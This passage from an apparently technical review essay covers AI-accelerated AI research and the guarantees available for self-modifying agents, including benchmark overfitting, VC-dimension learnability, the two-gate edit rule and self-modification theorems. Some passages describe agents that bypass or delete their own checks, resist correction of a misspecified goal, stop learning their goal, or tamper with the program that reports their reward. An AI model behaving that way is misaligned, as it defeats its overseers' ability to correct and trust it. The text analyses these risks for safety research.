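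METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

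METR's findings are compatible with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI had a model work alone on a problem that needed a new idea, whereas at Anthropic people can supply the ideas and reject bad results while the models do much of the remaining work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers direct and review code that Claude writes, and that each produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR also studied Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, which don't include inventing a training method.

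A disagreement remains over how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and uses a simple model of how the two combine:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubled the amount of labour and research compute stayed the same, progress would be only about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling both labour and research compute would also double the speed. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

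## What test scores can guarantee

Most self-modifying systems built so far keep a change if it scores better on a test, whereas a Gödel machine requires a proof that the change is an improvement. Testing requires no axioms about the world, but a score only estimates how well the new version will do on other tasks. The estimate becomes less reliable when a system tests many versions and keeps the best, or uses the same test repeatedly.

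### The luckiest of 80 variants

Suppose a system produces 80 variants of an agent, and every one of them truly solves 30% of tasks. Each variant takes its own test of 60 randomly chosen tasks. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 60) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the true value, so the best variant will appear to solve about 44% of tasks. On new tasks it will solve 30%, like all the others.

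The Darwin Gödel Machine also ran for 80 cycles, but its gain of 30 points on SWE-bench is too large for this kind of luck to explain. If all variants attempt the same 60 tasks, an easy set raises every score without favouring any variant. Randomness in the language model's output can still favour one variant over another.

Chance can also make a harmful edit look like an improvement. If an edit lowers the true success rate from 30% to 27%, and the old and new versions each take a separate 60-task test, the new version will still score higher about one time in three. With 6,000 tasks per test, the standard deviation of each score falls to 0.6 points and such mistakes become very rare. But at the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 for 60 tasks, testing one agent on 6,000 tasks would cost about $35,000.

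### Reusing a held-out test

The usual remedy is to test on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search. If researchers choose a variant before testing it on these tasks, luck in the search no longer inflates the score. But if they use the result to choose the next change, the held-out tasks become part of the search. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that this can easily lead to overfitting, even though the system never trains on the tasks.

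For example, suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and a program fills in 100 answer sheets at random. The best sheet will get about 63 answers right. If the program reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets, the combined sheet will get about 79 right. The program used only the total scores and no knowledge of the subject, so it would get about 50 right on a new set of 100 questions.

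*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for how large a test must be to score several models reliably:

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of tasks, T is the number of models, ε is the largest acceptable error in a score, and δ is the acceptable chance that any score is off by more than that. The formula assumes that earlier results don't influence later models. If they do, T has to include every model that any sequence of results could have produced. With one accept-or-reject decision after each test, 80 rounds could produce about 2⁸⁰ different models.

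For 80 models, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| How the system uses the tests | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| It fixes all 80 models before testing any | About 1,600 |
| It reuses one test and learns only whether each model was accepted | About 11,800 |
| It takes a new test for each model | About 129,000 in total |

A test can be reused if the system learns very little from it each time. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits use far more information, because the model that requests them reads records of failed tasks.

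The reusable holdout, proposed in the 2015 paper, limits how much information about the held-out tasks leaks into the search. It compares a model's score on the search data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are similar, it returns the search score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out tasks. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted models this method can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out tasks.

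### Learnability and capacity

A self-modifying agent may also need to keep learning after it changes itself, and some changes remove any guarantee that it can. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this happens.

Under a standard definition of learning from samples, a learner receives randomly drawn examples with correct labels and picks a rule from a family of rules. The family is learnable if, with enough examples, the learner's error on new examples will probably be close to that of the best rule in the family. The same number of examples must be enough for every possible distribution of the data.

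Whether this is possible depends on the family's capacity, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a thermostat can use any rule that says "heat if the temperature is below some threshold". It can label a single reading either way. But for any two readings, such as 17 and 20 degrees, no threshold makes it heat only at the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. If the thermostat can instead use any list of temperatures at which to heat, it can fit any set of labels. The dimension is then infinite, and a perfect fit to 20 readings is no evidence that the thermostat will label the 21st correctly.

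For a family with VC dimension K, the following holds for all its rules at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|error on new data − error on n examples| ≤ c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on the family or the data. The estimates get better with more examples and worse with more capacity.

### The theorem

An agent that rewrites itself may move from one family of rules to another. Wang and colleagues combine all the families the agent could reach into one. They prove that this combined family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

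If the dimension is a finite number K, the bound above covers every rule the agent could use. Whichever family the agent ends up with, the rule that best fits the training examples will do nearly as well on new data as the best rule in that family. The number of examples needed grows roughly as (K + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

If the dimension is infinite, then for any number m of training examples, there is some set of 2m examples that the agent's reachable rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from this set, and each example's label was set by a coin flip. The m training examples cover at most half of the set, and the agent can only guess the other labels, so its average error is at least 25%, even though some reachable rule makes no errors. This holds for every m, so no number of training examples is always enough.

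An earlier version of the paper limited the capacity of each family separately, which is not enough. Suppose each rewrite leaves the agent with a single rule, a table of answers that matches the data so far. Each family then has a VC dimension of 0, but if the agent can reach a table for any set of labels, the combined family has an infinite VC dimension.

The proof applies standard results about fixed families to everything the agent could become. Changing the architecture therefore matters only if it changes which rules are available, and no change to the learning rule can make up for infinite capacity. Even finite capacity may not be enough if the agent moves to a computer with less memory. A thermostat with eight bits for its threshold can store only 256 values, so it cannot learn every possible threshold, even though the VC dimension of the family is still 1.

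Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will keep increasing their capacity until learnability is lost. The proof assumes that another increase is always available, that it never makes the fit to the data worse, and that the agent's utility function rewards capacity itself. The last assumption matters most, because an agent that valued only its fit to a fixed set of data would have no reason to continue once the fit was perfect.

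### The two-gate rule

To keep capacity bounded, Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it passes two checks:

- Its error on a separate validation set is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- The new version belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most a set limit.

Here ε is the largest difference between validation error and true error for any rule in the fixed family, as given by the bound above, and τ is the smallest true improvement worth accepting. In the worst case, the old version's true error is ε lower than measured and the new version's is ε higher. The margin covers both differences and leaves a true improvement of at least τ.

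If ε is 3 points and τ is 1 point, an edit has to reduce the validation error by at least 7 points. If the agent starts with a true error of 40% and the best rule in the fixed family has an error of 20%, it can accept at most 20 edits.

The agent can use the same validation set for every edit, because the bound already covers every rule the agent might try. This holds only if the designers choose the family, the limit and the margins before looking at the validation data.

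The guarantee requires far more data than most self-editing agents use. With 60 tasks and 80 candidates fixed in advance, the formula for test size gives an ε of about 26 points, so an edit would have to raise the score by about 52 points. A statistical test designed to compare two versions could work with a gain of about 27 points, but few single edits improve an agent that much.

Passing both checks does not ensure a good agent. The current version of the paper guarantees a result close to the best in the agent's final family, but that family could be poor. With high probability, the rule prevents harmful edits, but it does not find useful ones.

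The agent must also be unable to weaken the checks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) write in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent that can bypass or delete a check turns it into "another object of optimization". They suggest putting the checks in protected hardware or an outside approval system, or applying the same limits to any edit of the checks.

### Limited experimental evidence

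In an experiment in the earlier version of the 2025 paper, the two-gate rule allowed a few edits and then no more. Agents without the rule kept changing their models, and their error on test data increased.

The 2026 paper describes a small, related experiment on whether too much training makes a model harder to correct. One model trained until its training steps added up to 2.40, and the other until they added up to 5.76. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training error was 0.030 for the first model and 0.058 for the second. After the same corrective training, the first model gained 0.50 percentage points and the second gained 0.44.

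These results are weak evidence. The reported uncertainty in each error gap, 0.034 and 0.037, is larger than the difference between the gaps, and the same is true of the gains from correction. The experiment also kept the family of models fixed, so it did not test the theorem about capacity.

### Large networks and programs

Large neural networks work well in practice even though bounds of this kind say nothing useful about them. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating a network's capacity as roughly W × ln W, where W is the number of weights. For a million weights, that is about 14 million. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and c = 1, the bound allows the error on new images to differ from the training error by

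√(14,000,000 / 50,000) ≈ 17

But an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Networks of this size still classify most new images correctly. The guarantee has to cover every possible distribution, including images with random labels, whereas real images have regularities that gradient descent tends to find. A network that exceeds the capacity limit therefore loses the guarantee but may still learn.

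In the earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues reply that a single oversized network may generalise well, but that the risk accumulates when an agent repeatedly enlarges itself. This is plausible, but the theorem does not show it.

An agent that can write any program has unlimited capacity, because a program can contain a table of answers. Limiting the length of its edits makes the capacity finite. If each character comes from a set of 100, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible edits of 100 characters. With T = 10²⁰⁰, the formula for test size gives about 93,000 tasks for 5-point accuracy. A test of this size would cover one such edit to a given program, however the agent chose it.

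All these guarantees also assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the test. They would not have prevented the result in the ELITE study, where agents selected by their scores on one benchmark barely improved on other benchmarks.

### An agent that judges its own future

An agent could predict the consequences of a modification and decide for itself whether to make it, instead of using an outside test. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this is harmless under strong assumptions.

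At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 each time, and utility one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. Its total utility is therefore at most 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose the agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it continues as before, it expects an average utility of 0.6. After the change it would no longer care about winning, and its original utility function would rate its play at 0.1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of evaluating the change:

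| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of continuing | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | By its current function, predicting how its behaviour will change | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change or damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse it.

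Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. Suppose the present policy is optimal but selects a next policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so this choice has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. An optimal policy would not make that choice, so the next policy must also be optimal, and the same argument applies to each policy after it.

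*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options. Such an agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, as long as it acts equally well.

The theorem assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows which of its actions will modify it. It also assumes that modifications affect the world only through the agent's later behaviour. It doesn't rule out tampering with the input to the utility function, so the chess agent might still alter the program that reports its wins.

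"Harmless" here means harmless to the goal the agent started with. If the designers specified that goal incorrectly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they designed it to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because its current goal gives it no reason to adopt a different one. It may also remove a built-in habit of exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility.

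*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, describes a reinforcement learning system that applies the idea of judging changes by current utility. The system treats each new experience as a possible modification and predicts how training would go with and without it.

### When the agent is only nearly optimal

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect optimisation. Their agent starts with a policy whose expected total utility is within ε of the best possible. They prove that its expected loss of future utility, measured from step t, can be as large as

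min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

and that this worst case is nearly achievable. A loss of size L at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × L at the start. The agent's initial error is at most ε, so L can be at most ε / γᵗ⁻¹. The allowed loss therefore grows like compound interest, by a factor of 1/γ at each step.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it works and 0 for each step it rests. With γ = 0.99 and an allowed error of ε = 0.01, the most it can earn from any step onwards is 100 in discounted reward. If it works for 917 steps and then switches to always resting, it loses less than 0.01 measured from the start, so its original policy is within the allowed error, but it loses all 100 measured from step 918. With γ = 0.9, the same allowed error permits a total loss within about 70 steps.

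The agent accepts the switch because it heavily discounts losses at distant steps. People who care about those steps may have added the discount only to make planning easier, and the loss still matters to them.

Self-modification is only part of the problem in this example, because an agent that could not modify itself might also follow a fixed policy of working for 917 steps and then resting. Tětek and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent without self-modification stays within ε of the best possible result in every situation it encounters. The self-modifying agent has to meet this standard only at the start, and its later policies may not meet it.

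An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge does not get worse over time in this way, because its later policies remain the best according to its beliefs. But its losses can be large from the beginning. In one example, the agent earns utility only until its first failure. One action never fails and another fails 2% of the time, but the agent believes that both fail 1% of the time. It may therefore choose the worse action every time and, with γ = 0.99, lose about two thirds of the achievable utility.

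Agents that accept edits based on noisy scores are imperfect optimisers, so Everitt and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to them. Tětek and colleagues' result describes the worst case and assumes that nobody corrects the agent, so it does not show that these agents will decline. If the system keeps earlier versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, someone can restore the policy that was still working at step 917.
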